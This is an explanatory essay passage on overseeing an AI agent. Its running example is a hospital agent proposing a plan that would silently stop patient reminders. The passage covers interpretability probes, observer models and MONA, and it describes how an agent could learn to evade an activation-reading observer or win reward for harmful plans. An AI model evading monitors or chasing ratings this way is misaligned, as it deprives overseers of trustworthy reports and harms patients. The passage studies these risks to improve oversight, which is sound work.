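Christiano and colleagues suggest informally that a model knows a fact if some feature of its calculations reliably changes with the fact and this helps the model perform better. A developer could test for this by building pairs of simulated hospitals that differ in only one respect, such as whether the new system sends the reminders itself. If the agent foresees the missed check-ups, something in its activations should differ between the two hospitals. If it deletes old routines only out of habit, it will delete the routine in both, and nothing in its activations will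 change with the effect on patients.

The developer can't tell from the agent's choice of plan whether it foresees the missed check-ups. It may foresee them and still propose Plan A in both hospitals, because the manager rates that plan highly in both. A failed search through the agent's activations isn't conclusive either, since the developer may have looked in the wrong place.

Existing experiments suggest that training can produce either result. Karvonen and colleagues' models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. They seem to have learned to produce the right words in a familiar setting more than the facts themselves. In contrast, Cywiński and colleagues trained one of their models on answers that suited a man or a woman, without ever telling it the user's gender, and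 it came to represent the gender clearly enough for their tools to read it.

If the agent is acting only from habit, its forecast is no better than the manager's, but the patients suffer the same harm. Paying the agent for honest reports can't help, because it has nothing to report. The habit came from training, in which some attempts earned more than others for reasons that nobody noticed.

Reading activations may still help people find that explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. MONA works on habits more directly. It doesn't count later rewards towards an early step, so those rewards can't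 turn the step into a habit.

### What the manager could still learn

The methods have worked best on present facts, some of which could help the manager. The agent has read the old code, so she could ask an observer whether Plan A removes anything that contacts patients. If the answer is yes, she and her AI assistants could work out what happens when the messages stop. This would give her some of the agent's information, but not the conclusions it reached by reasoning better than she can. She would also have to ask the right question, though a standard list of questions for every plan would make that more likely.

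Using the manager's better-informed rating in training creates a harder problem. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. But if the manager marks Plan A down because the observer mentioned the reminders, the observer's report has affected the reward. Training then favours plans for which the observer reports nothing alarming. Some of those plans will be harmless, but others will come from an agent whose calculations have become harder to read.

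The hospital could use the observer only to decide whether to carry out a plan, and keep its reports out of the ratings. That would protect the patients from Plan A, but the agent would still earn 0.90 for proposing it.

The vault's design suggests a compromise. Its predictor learns only from the accuracy of its predictions, so if developers keep it separate from the agent, it never learns from the manager's ratings to hide anything. She could then let its answers affect her ratings. The agent might still learn to propose plans that the reporter is wrong about. The manager would also learn only what the predictor expects, which may be less than the agent knows about its own plan.
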